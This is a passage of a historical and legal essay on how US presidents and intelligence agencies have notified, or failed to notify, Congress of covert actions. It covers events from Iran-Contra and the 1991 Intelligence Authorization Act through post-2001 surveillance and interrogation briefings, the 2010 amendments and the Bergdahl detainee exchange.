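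But these consequences depended on exposure, and a duty to notify is supposed to work before that. Officials saw the danger in June 1984, when they discussed impeachment, but they responded by seeking a legal opinion and guarding the secret more closely instead of telling Congress. After the Hasenfus crash, their denials held up long enough for the contra funding to go through. The scandal broke only when a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran.

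The consequences also fell mostly on subordinates. In the Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*, Walsh concluded that Reagan's senior advisers had tried to make scapegoats of McFarlane, Poindexter and North to protect the administration for its last two years, and that in an important sense they had succeeded. He also blamed Congress for accepting the story of a runaway staff and avoiding a confrontation with a popular president. The Village Voice's *Iran-Contra*, written when Walsh's report came out, also placed the continuing crisis in Congress rather than in the executive branch. Reagan served out his term. Vice President Bush, who had received regular briefings on the Iran sales, won the 1988 election.

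### The pardons of 1992

On December 24, 1992, a month before he left office, President Bush pardoned Weinberger, Clarridge, George, Abrams, Fiers and McFarlane. The pardons changed little in practice for McFarlane, who had completed his probation, and for Fiers, who was close to the end of his. They mattered more for George, Weinberger and Clarridge, whose cases were still open. A jury had convicted George only 15 days earlier, and he was awaiting sentence. Weinberger's trial was to begin on January 5, and Clarridge's was due in March.

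Weinberger's lawyers had indicated they would call Bush as a witness. That same month Walsh had learned that Bush had kept a diary with notes relevant to the affair and had not handed it over, despite requests in 1987 and early 1992. Bush then refused a final interview. Without the trial, he never had to testify in court about what he knew.

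## The dispute over "timely fashion" and the 1991 law

The prosecutions and pardons dealt with individual officials and did not settle how long a president could lawfully keep a covert action from Congress. The 1980 Act required a president who had skipped prior notice to inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion," and Reagan told them nothing for almost ten months after signing the January 1986 finding. Congress and the executive branch argued over what that phrase meant until August 1991.

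### The Justice Department's opinion

After the sales became public, Meese asked the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch on the law, to review Reagan's decision to postpone notice. In *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(B)*, dated December 17, 1986, Charles Cooper concluded for the office that Reagan could lawfully keep the operation from Congress until he believed that disclosure would not interfere with its success.

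Cooper worked from a short, flattering account of the facts. As he understood it, the president had spent "the past several months" on a secret diplomatic effort, in which the United States supplied limited quantities of defensive arms to strengthen Iranians who wanted better relations. He left out the Israeli shipments of 1985, the finding that Reagan signed after one of them, and the money for the contras, which Meese had announced three weeks earlier. In a footnote he blamed "urgent time pressures" for not covering the arguments on both sides, but said this did not change his conclusion.

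Cooper began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to the president. He wrote that in foreign affairs this power includes all the discretion any sovereign has, except where the Constitution assigns it to another branch, and that secret negotiations and intelligence operations are at its core. He relied most on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. He also cited a nineteenth-century ruling that protected a naval officer who had shelled a Nicaraguan town on the president's orders. He reasoned that if presidents could use force on their own authority to protect Americans abroad, Reagan could use the milder means of the Iran operation.

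Few people in the dispute denied that presidents may negotiate in secret. The weak point in the argument is the inference that they may therefore do so without any duty to report. In *Curtiss-Wright* Congress had authorized the president's action, an arms embargo, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when a president acts against a statute. Justice Robert Jackson had raised this objection in 1952, and Cooper answered it in a footnote, saying that the Court's broad language was essential to its decision. Cooper also quoted Jackson's view that presidential powers fluctuate depending on whether they agree or conflict with those of Congress. On that view, Reagan's position was weaker because Congress had passed a reporting law.

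Cooper then relied on the well-established principle that courts prefer an interpretation that avoids constitutional trouble when a law's words fairly allow one. He concluded that any ambiguity in a statute touching foreign policy should be resolved in the president's favor. He stretched the principle by writing that "almost any" attempt by Congress to limit the president's discretion abroad raises a constitutional question, which would decide nearly every such dispute for the president before anyone had looked closely at the statute. The 1980 Act also took no decision away from the president, since it expressly denied the committees a right of approval. Cooper's best answer was that the Court in *Curtiss-Wright* had approved George Washington's refusal to give the House papers on treaty talks that were already over, and that a president should be freer still to withhold information while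 talks continue. But Washington was refusing a request from one chamber, and no statute required him to comply.

Cooper made some good points about the text. The 1980 Act says what a president must do when there was no prior notice, so Congress plainly expected such cases. The Act requires agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed," which the Senate committee said meant without delay, but it uses looser words for the president's later report. Cooper concluded that "timely" means as soon as the president judges that telling the committees will not interfere with the operation's success. He wrote that the law left the president "virtually unfettered discretion."

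The 1980 debates fit this reading badly. Cooper quoted an exchange in which Javits asked on what grounds a president could withhold information from both the committees and the leaders. Huddleston answered that a president might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice but could not claim "the identical authority" to withhold timely notice. Cooper used the first half of this answer to argue that any further limit on the president should be read narrowly, but the second half is about exactly such a limit and supports the opposite conclusion. Cooper also argued, wrongly, that the right to withhold prior notice would be meaningless if the president could not stay silent until the operation was over. In Colby's example of a cable that needs a reply within three hours, the right would be useful because a president could act first and tell Congress the next morning.

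Another difficulty was a December 1985 funding law that let the CIA spend from its contingency reserve only after notifying the committees. Cooper admitted that the provision, read literally, might require advance notice whenever intelligence funds paid for a covert action. But he called it clumsily drafted and read into it an implied permission to withhold this notice too. The committee reports gave him some support, because the committees had not expected the funding rule to cover activities that needed no report under the 1980 Act.

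### Could any delay break Cooper's rule?

Cooper would have the law accept any decision that was not "manifestly and indisputably unreasonable." Because the president alone judges whether disclosure would do harm, it is hard to think of a delay that would fail that test while an operation continues. Cooper added that several related operations might count as a single undertaking, which would postpone notice of the earliest until the last was finished.

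The Iran sales illustrate this because they continued after the first 1,000 American missiles had freed no hostages. Under Cooper's rule, each new shipment renewed the president's right not to tell Congress, so an operation that failed slowly could stay secret longer than one that succeeded at once. The sales were supposed to free the hostages, but kidnappers were still taking more in the fall of 1986.

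In principle, a president would break the rule by saying nothing after an operation had ended and nobody was in danger. But the committees could object to the delay only after learning of it. Cooper also gave no reason why telling eight congressional leaders would have put the Iran operation at risk, although Congress had created that option for presidents who feared leaks.

### Two readings from the investigating committees

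The majority of the committees investigating Iran-Contra rejected Cooper's position in November 1987. *Iran-Contra Affair* finds that the silence about the contra operation "violated" the 1980 Act. It finds that the delay in reporting the Iran sales "abused" whatever flexibility the Act contained, but does not plainly call that delay illegal.

The difference depended on whether Reagan had made a decision. Only the president can limit or delay notice. Reagan had publicly denied knowing about the contra operation, so he could not have decided to hide it, and the ordinary duty of prior notice applied. His denial, which protected him politically, made the legal case against his staff simpler. The majority reached the same conclusion about a lesser-known operation, in which the NSC staff used Drug Enforcement Administration agents in 1985 and 1986 to try to free the hostages. Nobody told Congress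 about it, and Reagan had not decided to withhold notice.

Reagan had made a deliberate decision on Iran, so the majority had to argue about what the Act allowed. The majority thought the 1980 debates had recognized only lack of time as a reason for skipping prior notice. Huddleston had said so, and the only such case Inouye could imagine was an attack on the country. However, the same chapter describes the 1980 text as a compromise that let Congress and the president go on disagreeing, and Carter's officials had never accepted that only emergencies justified skipping prior notice. This is probably why the majority chose the word "abused."

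The majority also dismissed the danger to the hostages, arguing that the captors had no use for dead ones. That was too confident, since Buckley had died in captivity. Its stronger argument was that the committees regularly held secrets on which American lives depended. The majority suspected that the administration had expected objections and might have dropped the plan rather than disclose it.

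Eight Republicans signed the minority report. Raul (1987), in *Declassification of Report/House Minority*, summarized its draft for the White House counsel. The minority held that Congress could not forbid a president to share information with other governments, ask them to pay the contras or negotiate secretly with Iranians. Its examples went back to the Continental Congress, and it wrote that almost every president since George Washington had used special agents. In one example, President Madison sent Joel Poinsett to South America in 1810, where he helped revolutionaries obtain arms and led a division of the Chilean army. The administration kept Poinsett's important reports from Congress, but no law then required Madison to report on secret agents. The minority conceded that Congress could use its control of money to end all aid to the contras, apart from information-sharing and diplomatic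 communication.

The minority agreed that Reagan had abused the power to withhold notice, but it opposed a fixed deadline because it said some operations could not be reported within 48 hours. It argued that existing rules ensured Congress would eventually find out about any operation and could then do the president serious political damage. The minority wrote, "We cannot believe any future President will miss the point."

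The minority's faith in eventual discovery does not fit the Iran case, where no oversight rule exposed the secret. By the majority's account, Congress learned of the December 1985 finding only when Poindexter testified about it under immunity. Members had relied on a similar prediction earlier. In the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *H.R. 3822, To Strengthen the System of Congressional Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (1988), Louis Stokes, the committee's chairman, recalled that in 1980 a majority of the House committee had wanted a clearer rule but deferred to a Democratic Senate and president. Supporters of the vague wording had argued that after Nixon's fall no president would hide a covert action from Congress.

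Russell Bruemmer, the CIA's general counsel, and Marshall Silverberg, a lawyer who worked for him, made the most measured case for leaving the law alone. In *The Impact of the Iran-Contra Matter on Congressional Oversight of the CIA* (1988), they argued that oversight had functioned well for fourteen years and that the affair did not call for an overhaul. They were defending their employer and partly their own work, because both had taken part in the CIA's internal review of the affair. But they accepted that the CIA should not have helped with the November 1985 missile flight without a finding, and they did not adopt Cooper's reading of "timely."

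They also raised a problem that a stricter deadline would not solve. A president who thinks a notice law is unconstitutional may be able to test it only by breaking it. If the president orders silence, the CIA must choose between the order and the statute.

### Two working days, then 48 hours

The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, Boren and Cohen, first tried to get better rules without a new law. They sent the White House a list of recommendations in July 1987. Reagan answered on August 7 that Congress would get notice within two working days of an operation's start in all but the most exceptional circumstances. Conner reports that Reagan put most of their recommendations into a directive on October 15.

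The directive, known as NSDD 286, required written findings, banned retroactive ones and barred the national security adviser and the NSC staff from running covert actions. A program would lapse unless the president renewed it after a yearly review. If the president delayed notifying Congress, the reasons had to be in writing, and a group of senior officials had to reconsider the delay every ten days.

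The committees objected that officials could keep renewing a delay every ten days indefinitely. The rules were also weak because they were set by a directive, which a president can replace or ignore. Reagan signed a directive in January 1985 requiring written approval of findings and notice to Congress under the law, but seven months later he approved the first missile sale by telephone.

Cohen introduced S. 1721 in September 1987, and House members drafted a counterpart, H.R. 3822. Both would have set a firm deadline for notifying Congress. The House bill would have required the president to tell the committees or the Gang of Eight before an operation began. If time was short and it was important to national security, the president could have acted first but would have had to notify them within 48 hours. The Senate committee approved Cohen's bill 13 to 2, and the full Senate passed it 71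 to 19 in March 1988.

Bob Livingston, the senior Republican at the House hearing in February 1988, answered that "bad facts make bad law." He quoted Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, on the six Americans hiding in Tehran. Turner said he would have found it hard to tell people on a life-threatening mission that he was going to discuss it with even half a dozen CIA colleagues who did not need to know.

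The Tehran escape does show the risk the bill would have added. Carter signed that finding five days before the six Americans flew out, so the bill would have required him to tell at least eight members of Congress while the Americans were still in hiding. It would also have required Reagan to tell them about his finding of January 17, 1986, weeks before the first missiles left American stocks. Members had to decide whether preventing another case like Reagan's was worth the added risk in cases like Carter's. The Senate vote suggests that most senators thought so.

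The House never voted on the question. Its intelligence committee approved H.R. 3822 in May 1988, but Reagan was certain to veto a 48-hour limit and the House lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. The bills died when Congress adjourned that fall.

### Bush's letter and his veto

After George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989, the committees asked him to disown Cooper's opinion. In April, Cohen offered not to sponsor another 48-hour bill if the administration returned to what he called the original shared understanding, that notice would come "within a few days." Staff on both sides spent months on the wording of a letter. Rostow (1989), in *Cohen Letter on Covert Action Notification*, describes a fruitless June meeting over two sentences on how the Constitution related to the deadline. Cohen then sponsored an amendment that would have barred the CIA from spending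 its contingency reserve on any operation that Congress had not been notified of in advance.

Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, told Bush that he would recommend a veto if the amendment survived. In *Letter to Senator Cohen Setting Forth Our Position on the Statutory Requirement*, a draft reply for Bush to sign, Scowcroft denied that any shared understanding had existed. He quoted Javits telling the Senate in 1980 that it was leaving the dispute "for another day." Scowcroft had the stronger historical argument. But if the drafters of 1980 left the question open, they also did not give presidents the nearly unlimited discretion that Cooper had found in the Act.

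The two sides reached a deal in late October. The Senate committee dropped a 48-hour requirement from its intelligence bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy*. On October 30 Bush wrote that he expected to give prior notice in almost all cases and, in the rare exceptions, notice within a few days. He kept the claim that he could delay longer under his constitutional authority. The letter quoted Cooper's phrase about "virtually unfettered discretion" without endorsing or rejecting it. The National Security Archive found that William Barr, who held senior posts at the Justice Department in these years and later became attorney general, gave provisional support to the idea behind Cooper's phrase and thought Congress's power over money "by no means limitless."

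With the deadline gone, the committees expected the rest of their reforms to pass and put them in the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal year 1991. Officials indicated until the night the bill passed that Bush would sign it. On November 30, 1990, after Congress had adjourned, he pocket-vetoed it by withholding his signature. He was the first president to veto an intelligence authorization.

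Bush objected mainly to the word "request." The bill counted as covert action any request by the United States that a foreign government or private citizen carry out a covert action on its behalf. In a memorandum explaining his decision, the White House (1990) protested that this would regulate diplomacy. Conner quotes the memorandum's warning that foreign governments might avoid certain subjects. The committees had meant to stop a president from getting others to do in secret what the law would make him report. They had written to Bush the day before that preliminary conversations to learn whether another government was willing would not count.

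Even the vetoed wording might not have covered Saudi Arabia, the contras' largest donor, because its ambassador offered the first payments after McFarlane told him how worried Reagan was.

The veto did little harm to the administration, because Congress had already provided the year's intelligence money in the defense appropriations act and the agencies kept spending it. Bush's popularity during the Gulf War then strengthened his position, while public interest in Iran-Contra faded. When the committees introduced new bills in 1991, they left out the word "request."

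### What the 1991 Act closed

The House approved the final bill by 419 to 4, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > House > Vote 228* (1991), and Bush signed it on August 14, 1991. It repealed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment and set out one set of rules for the whole government. The main provisions are now in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of title 50. The neighboring section 3094 deals with money. Read beside the events of 1984 to 1986, much of the law looks like a list of the methods that officials had used:

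| What officials did | The rule now | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan approved the first missile sale by telephone | The president must put each finding in writing; in an emergency, officials record the decision at once and write the finding within 48 hours | Congress cannot check for a record of an operation it has not heard about |
| Reagan signed a finding ten days after the CIA's airline had flown missiles to Iran | A finding may not authorize anything already done, apart from the 48-hour emergency case | Officials can still act without a finding and hide the fact |
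| Poindexter's aide kept the only signed copy in a safe | The chair of each intelligence committee receives a signed copy | The copy goes to the chairs as part of reporting to Congress, which the president may delay |
| The NSC staff ran the contra supply line and claimed not to be an intelligence agency | The rules cover every "department, agency, or entity" involved in a covert action, and a finding must list those taking a significant part | Officials may argue that an activity is not covert action at all |
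| Israel, Secord and Hakim carried out much of the work | A finding must state whether outside parties will pay for or take a significant part in the operation | It need not name them |
| Profits from Iran paid for contra supplies | No agency may spend any money available to it on covert action without a finding | Officials may claim that money in private hands does not belong to an agency |
| Officials looked for ways around the arms export law and the Boland Amendment | A finding may not authorize a breach of any statute | Executive branch lawyers decide at first what the statute means |
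| The CIA mined harbors under a finding that had ruled out direct American participation | The committees must hear of any significant change in an approved operation | The president decides what is significant |

The 1991 law changed whom the fourth rule covers. The 1980 Act placed its duty on agencies "involved in intelligence activities," which had let officials argue about whether the NSC staff was one. The new duty falls on any entity involved in a covert action, so an office is covered if it takes part. Section 3094 also forbids spending on a covert action until the president has issued a finding.

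Conner thought that the Act mainly turned existing practice into law. That is fair for most administrations, and Reagan's 1987 directive had contained several of the same rules. But a president cannot repeal a statute by signing another directive, and the practice had broken down in Iran-Contra.

### The definition and its exceptions

The Act also gave covert action its first statutory definition, as a government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" in which the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The wording is almost unchanged from the 1988 House bill. Bruemmer and Silverberg had praised that version because its exceptions matched work the CIA already did without findings.

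Four groups of activities fall outside the definition and need no finding under the Act:

- activities mainly meant to gather intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence, protection of government programs and administration
- traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support for them
- traditional law enforcement by American police agencies, and routine support for it
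- routine support for other agencies' open activities abroad

The Act does not define "traditional," but the committees explained the military exception when they passed the 1990 bill. An activity qualified if a US military commander directed it, it took place during or immediately before a military operation, and the American role in the operation as a whole was apparent or would be acknowledged. The armed forces can therefore keep a step secret, and even deny it, without a finding if it leads into an operation that the government means to acknowledge. Bush had insisted in his veto memorandum that the definition of covert action should not alter the armed forces' historic missions.

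The limits of the law enforcement exception can also be unclear. The majority report treated the use of drug agents to free the hostages as a covert action that Congress should have been told about. An administration that tried the same thing after 1991 could say its agents were investigating a kidnapping. That claim would be doubtful if their real task was to carry money to the kidnappers, but officials would decide whether the exception applied before anyone outside the executive branch saw the facts.

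### How "timely" survived

The 1991 law keeps the three levels of notice from 1980, including the duty to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" when the president gave no prior notice, and adds no deadline.

In June 1991 negotiators tried to define "timely fashion" indirectly, by adding a sentence to the report that would accompany the bill. It explained that notice in a timely fashion meant notice "within a few days." Courts and lawyers consult such reports when a statute is unclear. Frank Murkowski, a Republican senator, sent the text to Scowcroft and said it should win over certain Democrats.

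In *Letter to Senator Murkowski on Timely Notice Report Language*, Rademaker (1991) sent Scowcroft, for his signature, a draft reply opposing the addition. The draft argued that under existing law, a president could delay notice on constitutional grounds without breaking the statute, but that with the new sentence, the same delay might be a violation. It described this worry as far from technical because of the law on independent counsels, the kind of prosecutor Walsh was. Boyden Gray, the White House counsel, wanted the letter to signal a significant possibility of a veto and asked the Justice Department for an opinion.

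The exchange suggests that a definite deadline would have had some force, even with no penalty for missing it, because the White House feared that a clear rule would help a future prosecutor.

The published report was a compromise. The negotiators rejected Cooper's opinion and said that most of them took "timely" to mean within a few days. They added that their reading could not bind a president if the Constitution allowed him to wait longer. When Bush signed the bill, he said in his statement (White House, 1991) that the notice provision carried over the old requirement "without substantive change," and he repeated the intentions in his 1989 letters. Each branch could therefore cite its own document for its reading of the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* later observed that presidents had successfully resisted any requirement of notice within 48 hours.

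Reagan's finding of January 17, 1986, could meet most of the 1991 requirements with small changes. It was written and signed before the United States sold missiles directly to Iran. He would now have to list the agencies taking a significant part and disclose the use of outsiders. He could still order the CIA not to tell Congress, and the operation could go on spending money, because the ban in section 3094 ends once the president issues a finding, whether or not Congress has been told.

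## Limited and missed notice after September 2001

The 1991 law kept the Gang of Eight option. According to the Congressional Research Service, its drafters wrote that presidents should use it only for a covert action so sensitive, or so dangerous to life, that as few people as possible should know of it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush's administration usually briefed fewer than eight members of Congress on two programs that ran for years, one to intercept communications and the other to interrogate prisoners.

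### The surveillance program and the Gang of Four

On October 4, 2001, Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to monitor calls and internet messages entering or leaving the United States if one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. The NSA also collected bulk records of calls and emails, such as numbers, addresses and times. It did both without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires.

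On October 25, 2001, officials briefed the chair and ranking minority member of each congressional intelligence committee. They briefed the same four members again that year and in 2002, and once included the two leaders of the Senate subcommittee that handles defense spending. In October 2002 General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, testified at a public hearing on the September 11 attacks and asked members to find out from their constituents where Americans wanted to draw the line between security and liberty. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014), which the senator's current and former staff compiled, reports that 13 of the 15 senators and 18 of the 20 representatives on the two committees had never heard of the program at the time of the hearing.

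The administration later argued that it had met its duty by briefing the Gang of Eight more than a dozen times, according to a 2009 memo from Harvard's Belfer Center. The NSA counted 17 congressional briefings before the program became public in December 2005. But Adler and colleagues found that the party leaders of the two chambers first attended one in March 2004. Until then, officials had been giving Gang of Four briefings, which have no basis in statute or in the committees' rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019). Officials use them mostly for intelligence collection that they consider too sensitive for the full committees. The briefings are oral, and nobody takes notes or keeps a written record.

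The Gang of Eight option was a doubtful defense because it covers only covert action, and members who wanted full briefings argued that the program was not covert action. Two of President Obama's nominees, Dennis Blair and Leon Panetta, told the Senate the same in 2009, though neither had yet seen the classified files, according to the newsletter Secrecy News. Alberto Gonzales, Bush's attorney general, relied instead on the 1980 Act's clause about protecting secrets. Congress had deliberately narrowed that clause, and it cannot easily justify keeping a program from most of the committees for four years.

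Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained to Bush in January 2006 that members at these briefings could not take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues. Congress had not imposed these restrictions. Members who took part said the executive branch had insisted on them, and the Congressional Research Service found nothing in statute that stops the chairs and ranking members from sharing such information with their committees. Members followed the restrictions anyway, presumably because anyone who broke them would have been blamed for any leak.

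### Rockefeller's letter

Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate committee in January 2003 and received his first briefing on the program that month. After a second briefing on July 17, he wrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand. The journalist James Risen, whom Adler and colleagues quote, reported that officials had told Rockefeller he must write the letter himself. Rockefeller consulted the committee's minority staff director but did not tell him what the briefing was about.

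Rockefeller wrote that the activities raised "profound oversight issues." He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, because he could not consult staff or counsel, felt unable "to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard. Cheney never replied. The committee's leaders received no further briefing on the program until the following March.

The *New York Times* revealed the program on December 15, 2005, and officials answered that Congress had supported it. Rockefeller checked with Hayden that his letter contained nothing classified and released it on December 19. Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the committee, said he could not remember Rockefeller objecting at any of the briefings they attended together, but remembered him voicing support. The Washington Times (2005) reported Roberts's statement about a senator's means of influence: "Feigning helplessness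 is not one of those tools." Nancy Pelosi, who had received the first briefing as the senior Democrat on the House committee, said she had also written to the administration, but that her letter was classified.

Rockefeller's letter is better evidence than anyone's memory because he wrote it more than two years before the dispute. He opened by writing that he was reiterating his concerns, which suggests that he had already raised them at the briefing. But he did not ask Cheney to stop the program, and Hayden later told investigators that nobody at the briefings ever had. Roberts also reasonably argued that Rockefeller could have gone to him or to the other members who knew. Still, the secrecy rules made it hard for Rockefeller to turn his unease into a specific objection, because the program's main weakness was legal and he could not ask a lawyer about it.

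### The emergency meeting of March 2004

Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, concluded that part of the program had no adequate legal basis. James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify it for renewal. On March 10, 2004, the day before the authorization expired, Cheney and other officials called the full Gang of Eight to the White House Situation Room. They invited no one from the Justice Department.

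Gonzales, then the White House counsel, said the leaders had agreed the program should go on. When he repeated this to the Senate in 2007, Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader at the time of the meeting, denied that there had been a consensus. No public transcript settles the question. But a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden later leaked, says that Hayden continued the program on March 11 without the Justice Department's signature, partly because the members he had briefed supported it.

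Bush renewed the program that day without the department's certification. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. On March 19 Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet records in bulk, and in July the department got court approval for a similar program. More than two years of briefings had not led to this change, which was forced by officials inside the executive branch who knew the details and were ready to resign.

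After the *New York Times* story, the administration agreed in March 2006 to inform a seven-member subcommittee of the Senate committee. All the committee's members gained access to information about the program in May, five months after the story was published.

### The interrogation program

On September 17, 2001, Bush signed a memorandum authorizing the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. The memorandum did not mention interrogation, so a member of Congress who read it would not have learned about the methods the CIA later adopted. On August 1, 2002, the Office of Legal Counsel approved ten coercive techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first detainee.

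The Senate committee spent more than five years studying the program. In December 2014 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired it, released a 500-page summary of a classified report of 6,700 pages, as she told the Senate in the Congressional Record's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014). The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA had "actively avoided or impeded" congressional oversight, for several reasons:

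- The CIA first briefed the committee's leaders on the techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had begun using them.
- Bob Graham, then the chairman, asked for more information that year. The CIA did not respond, and its internal messages noted that he would leave the committee in January.
- The CIA restricted information to the chairman and vice chairman until September 6, 2006, the day Bush acknowledged the program publicly. By then 117 of the 119 known detainees had already entered its custody.
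- Briefings before and after that date contained inaccurate statements, including about how interrogators applied the techniques and what they learned from them.

The CIA also misreported what members thought. After several senators wrote to object, Hayden, by then the CIA director, told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program." In additional views that the Senate Intelligence Committee published with the study, Rockefeller wrote that he had "fought - and lost - many battles" for credible information. In 2005 he asked for more than 100 documents that the CIA's inspector general had cited, and the CIA refused to cooperate.

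The CIA (2014) rejected the charge of deliberate deception in a 2013 reply released with the study. It argued that misleading Congress on that scale would have taken a years-long conspiracy involving three former directors. It faulted the committee for relying on documents without interviews, which a criminal investigation had prevented. It also said that the White House had decided to brief only the chair and vice chair of each committee, that these leaders heard from the Agency regularly, and that the inspector general had told them about problems in the program. The CIA admitted that it had been "comfortable" with the restrictions, that some of its statements had been wrong, and that it should keep better records of its dealings with Congress.

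The two sides therefore agree that only a few members knew for four years, but disagree about how honestly the CIA informed them. The CIA's weak records make its claim of regular briefings harder to check. As in the Iran arms sales, the restrictions also kept likely critics inside the administration uninformed. An internal CIA email of July 2003 said the White House feared that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he learned what was going on.

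Wider notice led Congress to act. About a year after the full committees first heard of the program, House and Senate negotiators voted to limit the CIA to the interrogation techniques in the Army's field manual. Both chambers had passed the bill by February 2008, and Bush vetoed it in March.

### The plan to influence Iraq's election

The best-known case in which limited notice changed a policy concerns Iraq's January 2005 election. Time magazine reported in the fall of 2004 that the administration had prepared a finding for a CIA operation to help candidates Washington favored. Pelosi, by then the House minority leader and so one of the eight, protested strongly to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote in 2007 that Bush had signed the finding but withdrew it within days, after Rice came to agree with Pelosi.

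Most of this story comes from unnamed officials, and the finding has never become public. A White House spokesman said in 2005 that Bush had decided against covertly helping individual candidates, which supports the account that officials considered a plan and dropped it, but he did not say that Pelosi's objection was the reason. Seymour Hersh, also citing unnamed sources, reported in the New Yorker that year that the administration had gone ahead anyway, using retired CIA officers and money that Congress had not appropriated. If Hersh was right, the objection did not stop the operation but led the administration to hide it from Congress.

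If the accounts of Time and Ignatius are right, Pelosi succeeded where Rockefeller had not because she could understand the plan without a lawyer or engineer. She could object in one sentence that the United States was promoting democracy in Iraq while preparing to tilt the vote. She also heard of the plan while officials could still call it off.

### The program that Panetta disclosed

On June 23, 2009, four months after becoming CIA director, Panetta learned of a secret program that the Agency had begun after the September 11 attacks and kept from Congress for eight years. He ended it that day and told both intelligence committees within 24 hours. The program aimed to assemble paramilitary teams to kill al-Qaeda leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House committee investigating secret CIA counter-terrorism plan*. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney linked to secrecy of CIA program*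 reported that Cheney had directed the CIA not to tell Congress, citing people familiar with Panetta's account. Cheney's aide did not respond to the newspaper.

Former officials answered that the program had never become fully operational and fell well short of what the law required them to report. They said Hayden had told subordinates to brief the committees if the CIA took steps that foreign intelligence services might discover. He therefore based notification on the risk of exposure rather than the importance of the decision. Blair, by then director of national intelligence, thought the CIA should have told Congress but might not have been legally obliged to. He called it "a judgment call" in a Washington Post interview quoted by the blog Emptywheel (2009).

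The law covers any "significant anticipated intelligence activity," and a plan to kill foreign militants that has not yet begun seems clearly to be one. At the House Intelligence Committee's hearing *Legal Perspectives on Congressional Notification* (2009), Anna Eshoo, who led a House subcommittee's inquiry into the law, pointed out that the word "operational" does not appear in the statute. She also asked why the National Security Act had no penalties.

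Silvestre Reyes, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wrote that the CIA had misled the committee and lied to it at least once, according to Roll Call's *Intelligence Democrats* (2009). He made the charge during a partisan quarrel over Pelosi's recent accusation that the CIA had lied to members about waterboarding. The committee's inquiry ended in November 2010. Reyes said in *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010) that it had examined sixteen instances, under three administrations, in which intelligence agencies did not give Congress "complete, timely, and accurate information." He said "certain individuals" had fallen short of the agencies' standards. The report is classified, so the public does not know who they were or whether the inquiry confirmed Cheney's role.

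### The 2010 amendments

In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to end the president's power to choose which members of Congress to notify. Its version of the annual intelligence bill removed the Gang of Eight provision and had each intelligence committee write its own procedures for limiting notice. On July 8 the Obama White House said it "strongly objects" and threatened a veto, citing "a long tradition spanning decades of comity." Secrecy News noted that the tradition was only as old as the 1980 Act. The Senate kept the provision but tightened the rules for using it. The House accepted the Senate's version, and Obama signed it in October 2010.

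Under the amended law, a president who tells only the eight must give the reasons in writing. Within 180 days, the president must either give every member of the intelligence committees access to the finding or send them all a statement of why access must stay limited. Members outside the eight must also be told that a limited notice exists and given a general description of it. The president must now also give notice of significant changes to an operation in writing. In deciding which changes are significant, the president must consider factors such as the risk to life, the money involved and the likely diplomatic damage from exposure.

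Under these rules, the other members at least know there is something to ask about, as almost none did in October 2002. But the president can keep access limited by giving new reasons, and the 180-day rule applies only to covert action, so it would not have covered the NSA's surveillance if that program was intelligence collection. For activities other than covert action, a 2017 directive lets each agency decide what is significant enough to report, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hayden made that same decision about the program Panetta ended.

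Nobody outside the government can say how well the Gang of Eight option has worked in general. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service listed questions that the public record does not answer:

- Have presidents used the option only for highly sensitive covert actions that put lives at risk?
- Have they explained why they limited notice?
- When they gave no prior notice to anyone, did they later inform the full committees and give a reason?
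- Have the eight ever decided to tell the committees, as the law's sponsors expected?
- Have the committees ever tried to write procedures for such notices?

### Five detainees for Bowe Bergdahl

In 2014 the Obama administration broke a notice rule that, unlike the covert action law, was backed by a spending restriction. On May 31 it sent five Taliban detainees from the military prison at Guantanamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, whom the Taliban had held since 2009. That year's defense authorization act required the secretary of defense to notify several committees at least 30 days before any such transfer, and the defense appropriations act barred spending on a transfer that did not comply. The Pentagon began notifying the committees on the day of the exchange.

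Officials said that Bergdahl's health was failing and that his captors might kill him if the deal leaked. They argued that Congress could not have meant the rule to apply when a month's delay would endanger a soldier. If it had, they said, the rule would interfere with the president's constitutional duty to protect American lives. Obama had warned of such a conflict when he signed the authorization act in December 2013.

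The danger to Bergdahl was a real reason for speed, but it does not fully explain why the administration did not notify Congress in advance. Members of the House said after a classified briefing that 80 to 90 administration officials had known of the exchange beforehand. Officials had also discussed a similar trade with leaders of the relevant committees in late 2011 and early 2012. Feinstein recalled that those leaders had been almost unanimously against it, so by 2014 the administration knew what objections a notice would bring.

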